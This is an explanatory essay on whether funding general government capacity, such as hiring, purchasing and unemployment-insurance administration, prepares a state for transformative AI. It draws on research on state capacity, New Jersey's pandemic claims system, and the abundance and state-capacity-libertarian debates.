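# General state capacity as preparation for transformative AI

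## What is state capacity, and what does it mean to fund it as AI readiness?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, through money, law, staff, information and organisation. Social scientists use the idea to explain why some states can tax, police and serve their whole territory while others pass laws that change little outside the capital. Some philanthropic funders and policy writers have recently applied it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that ordinary improvements to government, such as quicker hiring, simpler purchasing rules and data systems that work, are among the best ways for a country to prepare.

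Broad reforms of this kind, such as shortening a hiring process, fall outside AI policy because they do not involve testing or regulating AI models. The obvious alternative use of the same money is to fund a specialist AI body, meaning a public organisation that tests, studies or regulates AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Scholars disagree on how to define state capacity. Some mean only the competence of the bureaucracy, others only the power to tax. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) offers a more general definition, which builds on what the sociologist Michael Mann calls infrastructural power, a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. The paper defines capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policy a government adopts and the outcome it wants. If two governments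 adopt the same policy for the same purpose, the one with more capacity is more likely to succeed.

This definition does not require the purpose to be good, and Lindvall and Teorell accept that it could be "even something sinister". A capable state can also carry out a foolish decision efficiently. Watney, who leads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, therefore asks for institutions that are wise as well as capable in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Watney uses "wisdom" to mean good judgement under uncertainty, including a sense of what one does not know. "Institutional competence" is a convenient name for capacity and wisdom together.

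### Five parts, and why a gap in one matters

Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise money. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson 2009) models it as a ceiling on the tax rate. People can always earn some share of their income without the tax collector seeing it, and a government shrinks that share by building an administration like the US Internal Revenue Service. The paper models legal capacity as a ceiling on how well the state can enforce contracts and property rights, which governments raise by setting up courts, employing judges and registering property. When writers on AI policy discuss law, by contrast, they usually mean whether an agency has the authority to act at all.

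Administrative capacity depends on the staff and on how managers choose and direct them. The standard example is a civil service that hires on skill rather than patronage. Informational capacity is the state's knowledge of its own territory and people, which Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) measure by checking for a national census, a permanent statistical agency and published statistical yearbooks. Technical capacity is the ability to build technology and to judge it. Academic lists seldom include it as a separate category, but AI is a good reason to do so. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models before companies release them and shares the results with CAISI, its US counterpart.

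These parts depend on one another. A court ruling has little effect if no official can enforce it, and a well-funded agency with no information will spend its money badly. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk, 2026) models effective statehood as a function S(C, F, A, L) of coercive, fiscal, administrative and legal capacity, and requires that ∂²S/∂xⱼ∂xₖ ≥ 0 for every pair of them. This means that improving one capacity raises effective statehood at least as much when another is strong as when it is weak. The condition is an assumption, not a finding from data, and the model does not include informational or technical capacity.

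Besley and Persson's model implies that fiscal and legal capacity are typically complements. Better contract enforcement lets people borrow and invest more, which raises incomes and gives the government more to tax. A government that can tax more also gains more from the extra income that better enforcement brings.

Lindvall and Teorell propose treating capacity as the product of revenue, staff quality and information, so the total depends mainly on the weakest of the three. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, a state with 0.9 for revenue, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information has a capacity of 0.081, while a state with 0.5 on all three has 0.125. Raising the first state's revenue score to 1.0 increases its capacity only to 0.09, but raising its information score to 0.2 doubles its capacity. A funder who accepts this model should look for the weakest component first, and should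 expect little from a grant that strengthens an already strong one.

However, Lindvall and Teorell also argue that states invest in particular resources, never in capacity in the abstract. These resources suit some tasks better than others, and no state does everything equally well. A superb tax office may do nothing to help defend a power grid. Complementarity is therefore a reason to care about the general condition of government, but it cannot show that any given reform will help with AI.

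### Measuring capacity

If capacity is a causal link, nobody can observe it directly. Researchers instead measure its ingredients, ask people how well government works, or give governments a task and see how well they do it.

Tax revenue as a share of the economy is the most common ingredient in measures of state capacity. In 2024 it averaged 34.1% across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, ranging from 18.3% in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark (OECD, 2025). The figure is easy to compare, but a government may collect little either because it cannot collect more or because voters prefer low taxes. Our World in Data's *State Capacity* also acknowledges this problem. A high tax share also does not guarantee that an agency can hire competent engineers.

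Measures based on perceptions are broader. The World Bank's government effectiveness index rates over 200 economies on the quality of their public services and civil service, how well their governments make and carry out policy, and how credible those governments' decisions are. It is one of six indicators that together draw on 35 sources, some of which are surveys of households and firms and others expert assessments. Statisticians rescale the answers and use a model to extract what the sources have in common.

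*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the World Bank's own account of the method, acknowledges that ideology, expectations and recent events can sway such perceptions. It also says that the indicators lack the detail to attribute a change to any particular reform. A funder would therefore struggle to use them to tell whether a grant worked.

The scores alone don't show whether a fall reflects a real decline in government or a more pessimistic public. The Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* reports that, on an index running from about −2.5 to 2.5, Britain's score fell by 0.65 between 2005 and 2024, from a much higher starting level than Afghanistan's, which fell by 0.54. British government may well have become worse, but it is hard to believe that it lost more ability to act than a state that collapsed in 2021.

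Direct tests of government performance don't depend on anyone's mood. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. The businesses and streets on the envelopes did not exist, so the only correct response was to send the letter back. International postal rules require every country in the sample to do this within a month, at the sending country's expense. Postal workers could not demand a bribe because the sender, an American professor, was not present. About 59% of the letters came back, 35% within 90 days. Rich countries returned 85% and the poorest group 32%. All ten letters to Czech addresses came back, after 52 days on average, while none came back from Russia.

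Some results are odd. El Salvador ranks second, behind only the United States, and in the country table by Chong and colleagues, Britain returned 90% of its letters but only 20% within 90 days. A bigger limitation is that returning a letter is a routine task with a known right answer. A post office can do it well in a country whose ministers would not know how to respond to an unfamiliar threat.

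Each of these measures also describes a whole country or is used to represent one. Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Capacity for Policy Implementation*, propose that researchers instead measure the staff, money, information systems, management, transparency, independence and accountability of single institutions. National averages can hide large differences between agencies, as the same group warn in *Rethinking state capacity*. Measuring single institutions seems more useful for AI, since a crisis would probably fall on a few agencies, whose strength may be far from the average. Even these measures would describe what a bureaucracy could do, which usually differs from what it does, as Williams (2020) points out in *Beyond State Capacity*.

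### Transformative AI and the state of progress

Winter and Bullock define transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition rests on the technology's effects rather than its abilities, a government cannot know in advance exactly what it is preparing for. Winter and Bullock conclude that it should aim for optionality by building up information, staff and legal powers before it needs them, and putting off heavy regulation until the need is clear. Their argument assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its form is deeply uncertain, that some government oversight will eventually be needed, and that institutions take years to build.

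Recent progress makes the first of those assumptions hard to dismiss. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and engineers at some of them had already reported this shift when Winter and Bullock published their essay in April. The essay also cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock judge that a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

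Watney reports that researchers at the AI companies see a realistic chance that AI systems will begin improving their successors in a self-reinforcing loop within 12 to 24 months. Watney takes seriously the objections that progress may come to depend on slow experiments in the physical world and that much expert skill isn't in any dataset. But similar objections applied one, two and three years ago, and almost every relevant measure kept rising.

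Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon make preparation urgent, but they also make broad reform look like a poor way to prepare if it needs a decade.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Supporters of broad reform as AI readiness often conflate three positions: that the reform is worth funding regardless of AI, that it also helps with AI, and that funders should pay for it mainly because it helps with AI. To keep these apart, let B be the good a reform does in ordinary conditions, and let A be the additional good it does in a transition to transformative AI, discounted for the chance that no such transition comes.

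Broad reform is worth funding regardless of AI if B alone exceeds the cost. A permit office that answers in weeks instead of years, for example, is a gain even if AI progress stops tomorrow. The claim that reform also helps with AI requires only that A is above zero. Watney argues that it is, because the building blocks of institutional capacity are the same in every policy area, so a government able to respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks is also likely to run clinical trials well. Lindvall and Teorell's point about specific resources is a reason for more caution, but even they would not predict that the overlap between areas is zero.

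The claim that AI should be the main reason needs much stronger support. A has to provide most of the justification without help from B, and it has to be larger than what the same money would achieve for AI readiness elsewhere, for example in a specialist AI body. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. A national treasury can perhaps reason like that, but a foundation with a fixed budget cannot, because a great many AI projects would pass such a test and it has to choose among them. Winter and Bullock also mostly recommend AI policy, namely reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, model testing, better security at AI companies, and hiring reform aimed at AI expertise. Their essay therefore gives only indirect support to general civil-service reform.

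A and B can lead a funder to different choices. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The first would rebuild an unemployment insurance system so that people who lose their jobs receive money in days instead of months. The second would let agencies hire security engineers in weeks. Under B, the unemployment insurance project probably ranks higher, since it serves many people in every recession. The hiring project ranks higher under A because it would help agencies respond to an AI emergency, which is a sudden harm or threat caused by AI that calls for public action within days to months. If a model like Mythos fell into hostile hands, for example, agencies would need people who can find and repair flaws at once.

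Even this ranking depends on a guess about what AI will do. If the first major shock is mass unemployment, the benefits system becomes the priority for AI readiness and the engineers matter less. So a funder whose main reason for supporting state capacity is AI has to say which emergencies it expects and drop some worthy reforms that would not help in them.

The case for funding state capacity as AI readiness depends partly on whether capacity helps in a crisis and whether money can build it. The Economics Observatory notes that many countries' results in the Covid-19 pandemic did not match their preparedness scores, so a high score does not guarantee a good response. In the mail experiment by Chong and colleagues, postal resources and technology explained only about 30% of the variation in performance between countries. Hiring on merit was associated with better performance, but higher relative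 pay for public employees was not. These are correlations, but they suggest that a larger budget is not enough by itself.

Whether added state capacity arrives in time depends on how the payoff lag, the time between funding a reform and the first improvement in what government can do, compares with forecasts for transformative AI, some of which are now as short as a year or two. A state that can find people, move money and enforce orders quickly can also do so for bad ends, so a funder has to subtract that risk from A before comparing A with anything else.

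## Why would ordinary government competence matter in an AI emergency?

Most of the work in an AI emergency would fall to officials whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and starts shutting hospitals down. Someone has to notice the pattern, work out its cause, decide what to do, find the legal authority to do it, carry it out and repair the damage. A specialist AI body could help establish what the model can do, but other officials would have to hire the extra engineers, sign the emergency contracts and send money to the hospitals.

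### From detection to repair

Hospitals would probably report the attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal office that helps protect civilian networks, and its staff would have to recognise dozens of separate reports as one event. Sudden changes are easiest to detect when an office already counts something routinely. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, recounts how new unemployment claims in the United States jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million as the Covid-19 shutdowns began. The jump was obvious because state labour offices report the number every week. Federal data on AI models are much thinner. Winter and Bullock describe a proposed rule under which AI developers would have reported safety-test results to the Commerce Department. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order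 behind it.

The government would need technical staff to understand the attack, for example at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency that houses CAISI. Health officials, the FBI and state governments would also need the results, but Winter and Bullock argue that agencies cannot set up secure channels for such information at short notice. Security clearances would probably slow the response too. Watney points out that many of the best AI researchers cannot join classified discussions, because the government has no quick way to vet people born abroad.

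The decision itself would rest with the president and Congress, and better administration may do little to speed it up. In July 2020 Congress let a $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits expire, and it did not agree on a smaller replacement until December because of a political dispute that better administration could not have shortened.

Agency lawyers and budget officials then have to give a decision legal force and funding. On 8 August 2020, with Congress deadlocked, President Trump announced a new $400 supplement, with the states to pay $100 of it. According to Evermore, the states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count ordinary benefits towards it, which made the scheme harder to run. When the funding ran out on 5 September, fewer than half the states had the programme working.

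Carrying out an emergency response depends on personnel, purchasing and computing offices. *Harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (Pahlka, 2024) describes a government technologist who wanted to buy cloud computing, which lets a website rent more capacity when traffic rises. The contracting officer needed a fixed quantity and explained, "We put in an order for 100 sandbags, we get 100 sandbags." Such a rule is ordinarily a nuisance, but it could be dangerous when demand surges. Providing money late does not solve the problem. Congress gave states an extra $1 billion to administer unemployment insurance shortly before it created the main pandemic programmes, but nearly every state's computer system still crashed in April 2020.

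Repair falls to auditors, fraud investigators and appeals staff. By May 2020 international crime rings were flooding the new programmes with false claims, and some states stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. In October states began demanding money back because the forms had not asked why people were unemployed in each separate week, even though the states had often paid those people correctly. Efforts to make lasting repairs have gone badly. Evermore reports that Congress halved the funding for improvements in 2023 and that the Trump administration later took back money the states had already received.

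Even so, the pandemic programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people, and Evermore, who works for a workers' advocacy group, judges them remarkably successful. The response was huge despite weak administration, which made it slower and more wasteful. Tech Talent Project's *Unemployment Insurance* cites a federal audit that found states took an average of 50 days to pay under the programme that extended benefits for the long-term unemployed.

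A rough calculation shows why general competence is attractive and why any one reform may disappoint. If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of going well, and the chances are independent, the whole response goes well only 53% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to 59%. Watney similarly argues that a failure in one area of policy can undo success in others, and calls this an "O-ring" failure, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

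### New Jersey's 7,119 pages

Unemployment insurance is a useful test because an AI shock to jobs could suddenly make this ordinary programme vital. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, says New Jersey has 7,119 pages of active rules for it. She argues that this makes the programme brittle, because it usually handles few claims but may have to handle ten or twenty times as many in a crisis. Robert Asaro-Angelo, then the state's labour commissioner, brought the rules to a legislative hearing two years into the pandemic. In his *Prepared Remarks to the Senate Labor Committee*, he said the federal government had issued more than 7,000 pages, compared with 77 for a state relief programme and 437 for one run by the US Treasury. The unemployment rules had also changed about 30 times in those two years.

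The surge in 2020 was even larger than Pahlka's figures. New Jersey Department of Labor's *New Unemployment Claims Surpass 500K for Three Weeks Since Pandemic Gripped NJ* (2020) lists 9,467 new claims in the week to 14 March, 155,815 the week after and 214,836 in the week to 4 April, a 23-fold rise in three weeks. According to Beach Radio's *Anger and incredulity at hearing on NJ’s unemployment system*, the eight weeks starting that March were the only ones in more than 33 years with over 50,000 claims.

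Long rules delay unemployment claims mainly because they force staff to review more of them. A computer can process a simple claim, but a trained agent has to check one that involves a second employer, a pension or a wrong answer on a form. *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023) found that agents might need up to five screens to check a single complicated claim. The state could not quickly add trained agents because the rules take so long to learn. Pahlka told the US Senate that in California, where the rules ran to almost 10,000 pages, one claims processor who had worked at the agency for 17 years still called himself "the new guy".

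New Jersey's agents did work much faster in 2020, serving about 9,600 claimants each, up from 4,500 the year before. To see why that was not enough, suppose the state normally gets 9,000 claims a week, 30% of them need an agent, and the agents have just enough time for those 2,700. Claims then rise twentyfold for four weeks before returning to normal, and every agent works at double speed until the backlog is gone. The table compares this with hiring twice as many agents in advance, or simplifying the rules in advance so that only 10% of claims need an agent.

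| Preparation before the surge | Claims waiting after four weeks | Further weeks to clear them |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 194,400 | 72 |
| Twice as many agents | 172,800 | 21 |
| Simpler rules | 50,400 | 11 |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern would hold for many similar numbers. Doubling the staff barely reduces the initial queue, whereas simpler rules reduce the work that reaches the staff. Simpler rules would also make new agents quicker to train.

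Weekly certification, the form people use to confirm that they are still eligible, is a real example of the same problem. To protect its computers, New Jersey gave each claimant a 30-minute slot to complete the form. The website did not work well on mobile phones, although 52% of users visited it on one. By May 2020, more than 40,000 people a week were giving answers that blocked their payments. The state labor department's programmers wrote a process to clear these cases automatically, but the US Department of Labor made them stop using it in late 2021. Self-employed people had to wait for a new programme. When the state announced that it would start processing their claims, it had received more than 930,000 claims since mid-March and nearly 622,000 people were collecting benefits, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor's *NJ Labor Dept.: Unemployment Claims Top 900K Since Pandemic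 Began* (2020).

Asaro-Angelo blamed federal policy rather than old computers, noting that states with new systems were struggling too. What happened with certification partly supports him, though a commissioner facing angry legislators has an obvious reason to blame Washington. Federal rules were the reason so many cases needed an agent, although old technology kept the state from lengthening the 30-minute slots. A grant to modernise New Jersey's software would have helped with the slots but left those rules in place. The software is also slow to replace. NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, published a project description in which the state still called its mainframe, more than 40 years old, "brittle".

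New Jersey did benefit from one earlier investment, the Office of Innovation it had set up in 2018. The office's technologists were already working with the labour department on tools for jobseekers when the crisis came, and they helped redesign the certification form within weeks.

An AI shock might not look like March 2020. If many firms laid off staff within a few months, claims would surge much as they did then. But if firms mainly stopped hiring, new graduates would have too little past income to qualify, so claims might stay low while unemployment rose. And if displaced workers could not find new jobs at all, many would use up New Jersey's standard 26 weeks of benefits. Faster processing would help little in the last two cases. The state would need different laws on who qualifies and for how long, which is why Evermore wants Congress to rewrite the programme now.

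### Do good outcomes share a cause?

Watney thinks the building blocks of state capacity are the same in every policy area: legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and the ability to put a policy into practice. Watney therefore expects good outcomes in different areas to be correlated, and adds that major laws tend to arrive in bursts after a shock. Within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, for example, the United States had created the space agency NASA and the defence research agency DARPA. Institutions with people and worked-out plans ready can use such moments well.

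The correlation is plausible, but no dataset can test it directly because it is a claim about possible futures. Even if it holds, a funder may not be able to change what causes it. Suppose the quality of a government's response to cyberattacks is C + u and the quality of its drug approvals is C + v, where C is shared and u and v are specific to each. The two will be correlated whenever C varies. But a grant has to raise C to help with both, because one that raises u improves only the cyber response.

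If a common factor makes governments good at both routine work and emergencies, it could be a shared system, such as the hiring process every agency uses, which reformers can sometimes change. It could also be national wealth, public trust or the quality of political leaders, which a foundation has little chance of changing. Comparing rich, well-run countries with poor, badly run ones cannot separate these explanations. Better evidence would come from a government that reformed its hiring or purchasing, if agencies not involved in the original reform then performed better in a crisis.

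New Jersey offers small examples of where general state capacity helps and where it doesn't. The Office of Innovation worked across programmes, and its staff moved from job-search tools to emergency claims with little delay. The certification rules, however, belonged to one programme, and no general improvement in the state's government could have removed them. Pahlka's account of why reform is hard also gives funders reason for caution. In the ChinaTalk interview, she says that almost every bad rule has a constituency that benefits from it, and that the binding constraint is the political system.

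The institutions Watney gives as examples of what to build are also narrower than Watney's argument. They include a stronger CAISI, independent auditors of AI companies, an accident investigator for AI and a reserve of engineers with security clearances. A better-staffed Congress comes closest to general reform, but Watney stresses its role in understanding AI and overseeing how the executive uses it. Someone could accept Watney's argument about shared building blocks and still spend most of the money on institutions that specialise in AI.

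### How far the case for early preparation reaches

Winter and Bullock give a different reason for acting early, one that doesn't depend on correlation. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. If a government waits until the danger is unmistakable, they argue, the best time for a measured response will probably have passed. Of their four assumptions, this one applies most easily to the rest of government. A state cannot replace a mainframe or retrain its claims staff in a month, as became clear in 2020.

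Winter and Bullock's conclusion that even a 5% chance of helping justifies almost any spending transfers less well, because it holds only if the measure is unlikely to do harm. If that 5% were split evenly between an improvement and an equally large setback, the expected benefit would be zero however much was at stake. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, and they chose proposals that they think carry little risk, such as testing models and protecting whistleblowers. Their case for spending freely therefore depends on a judgement about those proposals that doesn't automatically extend to rewriting civil-service law. They also cite the danger that governments will abuse new powers as a reason for leaving broader emergency authority off their list.

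Their hiring proposals come closest to broad reform. They note that AI companies can pay many times a government salary and that American government hiring procedures are outdated and slow. Changing those procedures for everyone would help an agency recruit nurses and accountants as well as AI researchers. But a special hiring authority for AI experts, or the reserve corps of private-sector specialists that they suggest, would meet the need for AI expertise without changing the rest of the system. Similarly, a secure channel among the dozen or so agencies involved in an AI emergency might be enough for information sharing. A funder who favours broad reform on these grounds would have to show that such exceptions fail or that they depend on the general system working. The emergency contracts and benefit payments in the examples above are the best evidence that they depend on it, since a reserve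 of AI experts could not process a million unemployment claims.

### Slow adoption, then a rush

*The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives another reason for broad reform. It argues that government must use AI itself to keep up with a society that does. Its evidence from early 2025 shows that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Department of Defense held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were especially far behind. The causes it lists are problems that ordinary reform already targets: too few technical staff, convoluted purchasing, old computer systems, scattered data, and careers in which trying something new brings more risk than reward.

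Forethought also expects governments that are slow to adopt AI now to adopt it recklessly later. A government that has used AI for years will have had time to test it on low-stakes tasks, and its staff will know where it fails. One that has held back may decide to automate within weeks after an attack or a public failure, which leaves less time for testing. By then, the systems may be more powerful and fewer companies may be selling them. This is plausible, and the hurried pandemic programmes show how badly a rushed launch can go, but Forethought offers no direct evidence that gradual adoption of AI is safer.

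The other danger is what Forethought calls state capacity collapse, in which the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. For that case, Forethought recommends building substitutes, such as independent auditors, agreements among AI companies, and institutions in other countries. A funder who thinks collapse is likely should put some money outside the federal government, where it would still be useful if reform failed.

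Critics of the adoption argument reply that government contracts bring AI companies revenue, which may speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Forethought concedes this risk and adds that other countries may respond by automating recklessly. Defenders of adoption answer that private customers and investors matter far more to AI companies than government purchases do. That is probably right about revenue, but it doesn't address a race between states. The critics also fear that officials who depend on AI products will be reluctant to restrict them, just as a government that runs on Microsoft Office would find it hard to ban Office. In-house experts might reduce that dependence, since they could compare suppliers and switch between them. A funder can support hiring these experts without supporting the purchase of more AI.

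A more basic objection is that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. Critics cite SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that they consider well written but that the governor vetoed in 2024. The veto supports their argument, but the bill is a less clear example of competence than they suggest. As Winter and Bullock explain, it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to amend it almost at once, unless they had already given an agency with technical staff the power to update the threshold.

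Finally, the critics doubt that people who worry about AI need to fund this work, since many others already care about efficient government. Defenders reply that few of those people expect transformative AI soon, so they will overlook the reforms that matter most if it comes. This is a reason to pay for particular changes that ordinary reformers would neglect, such as preparing a benefits system for a twentyfold surge, but a much weaker reason to add to existing funding for government efficiency in general.

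## Do state capacity libertarianism and the abundance agenda support the case?

Many people came to want more effective government without thinking about AI, including two groups that have shaped the recent American debate: libertarians who have come to accept a strong state, and liberals who think their own side's rules stop government from building things. Both groups give good reasons to improve government, but concluding that funders should do so mainly because of AI requires further premises about what AI will do and what else the money could buy.

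### Cowen's case for a strong state

In *What libertarianism has become and will become* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that libertarianism had almost stopped attracting new followers, partly because it had no good answer to some major problems, most of all climate change. Cowen still believed in the power of markets and blamed many American failures on excess regulation. But he blamed a weak state for others, including poor schools, congested roads, decaying infrastructure and an immigration system without workable courts. He called this view "state capacity libertarianism".

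Cowen thinks markets need a capable state because strong states made capitalism possible and still have to maintain it. Their current tasks include holding off China, protecting elections from foreign interference, and writing good law for intellectual property and the internet. People who want to privatise schools need a government that can run the existing ones well in the meantime. Shrinking the state also takes capacity. In Marginal Revolution's *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (2023), Cowen says the United States has too few lawyers and bureaucrats to lawfully repeal many regulations at once.

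Cowen distinguishes a strong state from a large or tyrannical one, but he warns that rapid increases in capacity can be very dangerous, as they were in Germany and Japan. This warning is a problem for anyone who wants capacity to rise quickly because they expect transformative AI within a few years.

The 2020 post doesn't mention AI. Samuel Hammond, then at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, made the connection later that month in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* (2020). He argued that social media and AI could make both governments and companies far more powerful, so states would have to keep order while building protections for privacy and civil liberties into the technology. He also worried about diffuse authority. San Francisco's mayor, for example, wanted more housing but faced a hostile city council and homeowners who fought even modest changes. Hammond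 still rejected Cowen's label as an oxymoron, because American libertarianism grew out of resistance to federal power.

### Scarcity by procedure

*Abundance* (2025), by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, makes a related argument, addressed to liberals. Its thesis, as quoted by its publisher, Simon & Schuster, is that Americans need to "build and invent more of what we need". The book blames shortages of homes, clean energy and public works largely on rules that solved the problems of the 1970s. Laws that made officials consider the consequences of their actions eventually made it hard for them to act at all. The Niskanen Center's *Abundance and the Permanent Problem* describes how courts also relaxed the rules on who could sue, giving activist groups a way to stop projects. The result was a "procedure fetish" inside government and a "vetocracy", a system in which many groups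 can block a decision, outside it.

In *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), an episode of Cowen's podcast Conversations with Tyler, Klein gives the example of a public toilet that San Francisco planned for a park that already had a water connection. The estimate was $1.7 million. At least seven agencies had a say, and the project also had to go through public comment periods and follow rules for grants and contracts. When Klein asked why it cost so much, officials said that other toilets had cost about the same and nobody had complained.

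Klein calls this "drift" because nobody asked for such a process, and contrasts it with rules that residents want, such as those that keep new housing off their street. Reformers can probably remove the products of drift without much public opposition, but to remove rules that people want, they have to win a political fight.

The book's definition of state capacity, which Commonweal quotes, is close to Lindvall and Teorell's. Klein wants to make the state more capable without necessarily making it smaller. He would bring contracted work back into government and let managers hire, fire and reorganise more freely.

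### Do right and left want the same thing?

Hammond and Jennifer Pahlka discussed this in Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity*, a panel held before the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, began work. Hammond approached state capacity from the right and Pahlka from the left, but Pahlka thought they agreed far more than they disagreed. Both wanted to make it easier to dismiss staff and to cut paperwork. They also criticised each party for weakening government so that the other cannot use it.

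Hammond and Pahlka disagreed about Schedule F, a plan to reclassify some federal officials so that a president could remove them more easily. Hammond hoped it would bring in new people. Pahlka replied that it would leave the slow dismissal process in place for most staff and make it harder for civil servants to tell politicians what the science shows. When the host asked for a reason to be hopeful, Hammond named Musk's efficiency commission and Pahlka named Direct File, the IRS's free online tax filing service.

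They also explained the problem differently. Pahlka described a "cascade of rigidity", in which flexible laws become rigid as they pass down through the bureaucracy. In the 1990s Congress told agencies to have a plan for their technology, and someone wrote guidance suggesting a particular kind of connecting software. The suggestion became a requirement as it passed through the Defense Department and the Air Force into a contract for GPS satellites. The extra software caused so many faults that the satellites had to ship with their old system.

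Hammond suspected that much of the rigidity was deliberate. He argued that liberals had built programmes around groups that would lobby to keep them, and gave the example of the federal food programme for mothers and infants. Under that programme, each state gives one manufacturer an exclusive contract for baby formula, and Hammond blamed this arrangement for the formula shortage during the pandemic. Patient administrators can fix a good deal if Pahlka is right, but on Hammond's account reformers first have to defeat the people who benefit.

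Pahlka's later ChinaTalk interview raises a difficulty for both. Legislators often agree on a programme's rules because they cannot agree on its purpose, so officials administer the rules without a shared goal. Pahlka also thinks that politicians designed work requirements for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to make the system work badly. The interviewer guessed that reformers could fix about 80% of the problems before reaching real ideological conflict. Pahlka liked the number but declined to give her own.

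On the panel, Pahlka said the Biden administration's drive to hire AI experts had fallen well short of its aims. In her account, agencies that were supposed to hire 50 AI specialists didn't know what to do with them, because nobody was in charge of the systems the specialists would have improved. She concluded that agencies first needed product managers with real responsibility. This is one practitioner's testimony, but it directly supports the view that special routes for AI hiring depend on the rest of the system.

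Cowen and Klein disagreed more sharply about AI in their March 2025 podcast conversation. Cowen thought laying off federal staff should be an early step in preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He imagined the foreign aid agency USAID using AGI to give away more money with about 350 employees. Klein also found the civil-service rules archaic, but he wanted to see AI do the work before anyone fired the workers. He expected AI to overwhelm some offices with new information, so they would need more people for a time.

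Cowen answered that gentler reforms had failed to clear away 50 years of accumulated rules, and that future administrations could repair the damage over 8 to 12 years. If the shorter forecasts for transformative AI are right, it could arrive before those repairs are made.

### The missing premises

Cowen's view supports funding broad reform mainly as AI readiness only through an argument like this:

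1. Markets need a capable state, partly because new technology needs new law. Cowen states this premise.
2. The American state lacks much of the capacity it needs. Cowen states this too.
3. AI will put weak institutions under so much strain that they may fail. Hammond states this in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023).
4. General reform will build the capacity that AI calls for, and will do so in time. The reader has to add this.
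5. The same money would do less for AI readiness elsewhere. The reader has to add this as well.
6. Therefore, funders should support broad reform mainly as preparation for AI.

Hammond defends the third premise with a scenario he calls informed speculation. In it, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, new drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and agencies can no longer keep track of the economy. Private companies gradually take over security and regulation. By the time engineers are ready to switch on a superintelligent system, no government is strong enough to stop them. The scenario shows how weak institutions could make a later catastrophe more likely, but Hammond does not estimate how likely. It also counts against the fourth premise, since high-trust countries in the scenario reform their civil services while the United States is held up by court cases, hiring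 problems and union protests.

The argument from abundance needs different additions:

1. Procedures that governments chose cause many shortages. Klein and Thompson state this.
2. Government can build again if it cuts those procedures and gives officials more freedom. They state this too.
3. AI will produce more good ideas than today's institutions can handle. Klein says this in the podcast, and Watney agrees.
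4. The procedures that slow building also slow the response to an AI emergency. The reader has to add this.
5. Removing them will help the government prepare more than it speeds up dangerous AI. The reader has to add this.
6. The same money would do less for AI readiness elsewhere. The reader has to add this here too.
7. Therefore, funders should support broad reform mainly as preparation for AI.

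The third premise is mainly about AI's benefits. Klein and Watney both give the example of medicine, where AI may suggest many more promising drugs while slow trials delay their approval. Faster trials would help against an engineered pandemic, but not against a cyberattack on hospitals. The fourth premise is plausible for purchasing and hiring rules, which affect almost everything a government does. It is much weaker for environmental reviews of housing or railways.

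### When faster building means faster AI

Data centres are the clearest case in which abundance and AI readiness conflict, because they supply the computing power that AI companies need to train and run their models. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* points out that opponents of data centres rely on public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures that abundance writers often want to cut back. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups in 49 states fighting about 1,500 planned data centres.

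The federal government has already relaxed some of these procedures. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, an executive order in July 2025 simplified certain environmental reviews, encouraged construction on federal land, and widened access to a federal permitting programme for projects needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. None of these measures helps an agency test a model or respond to an attack.

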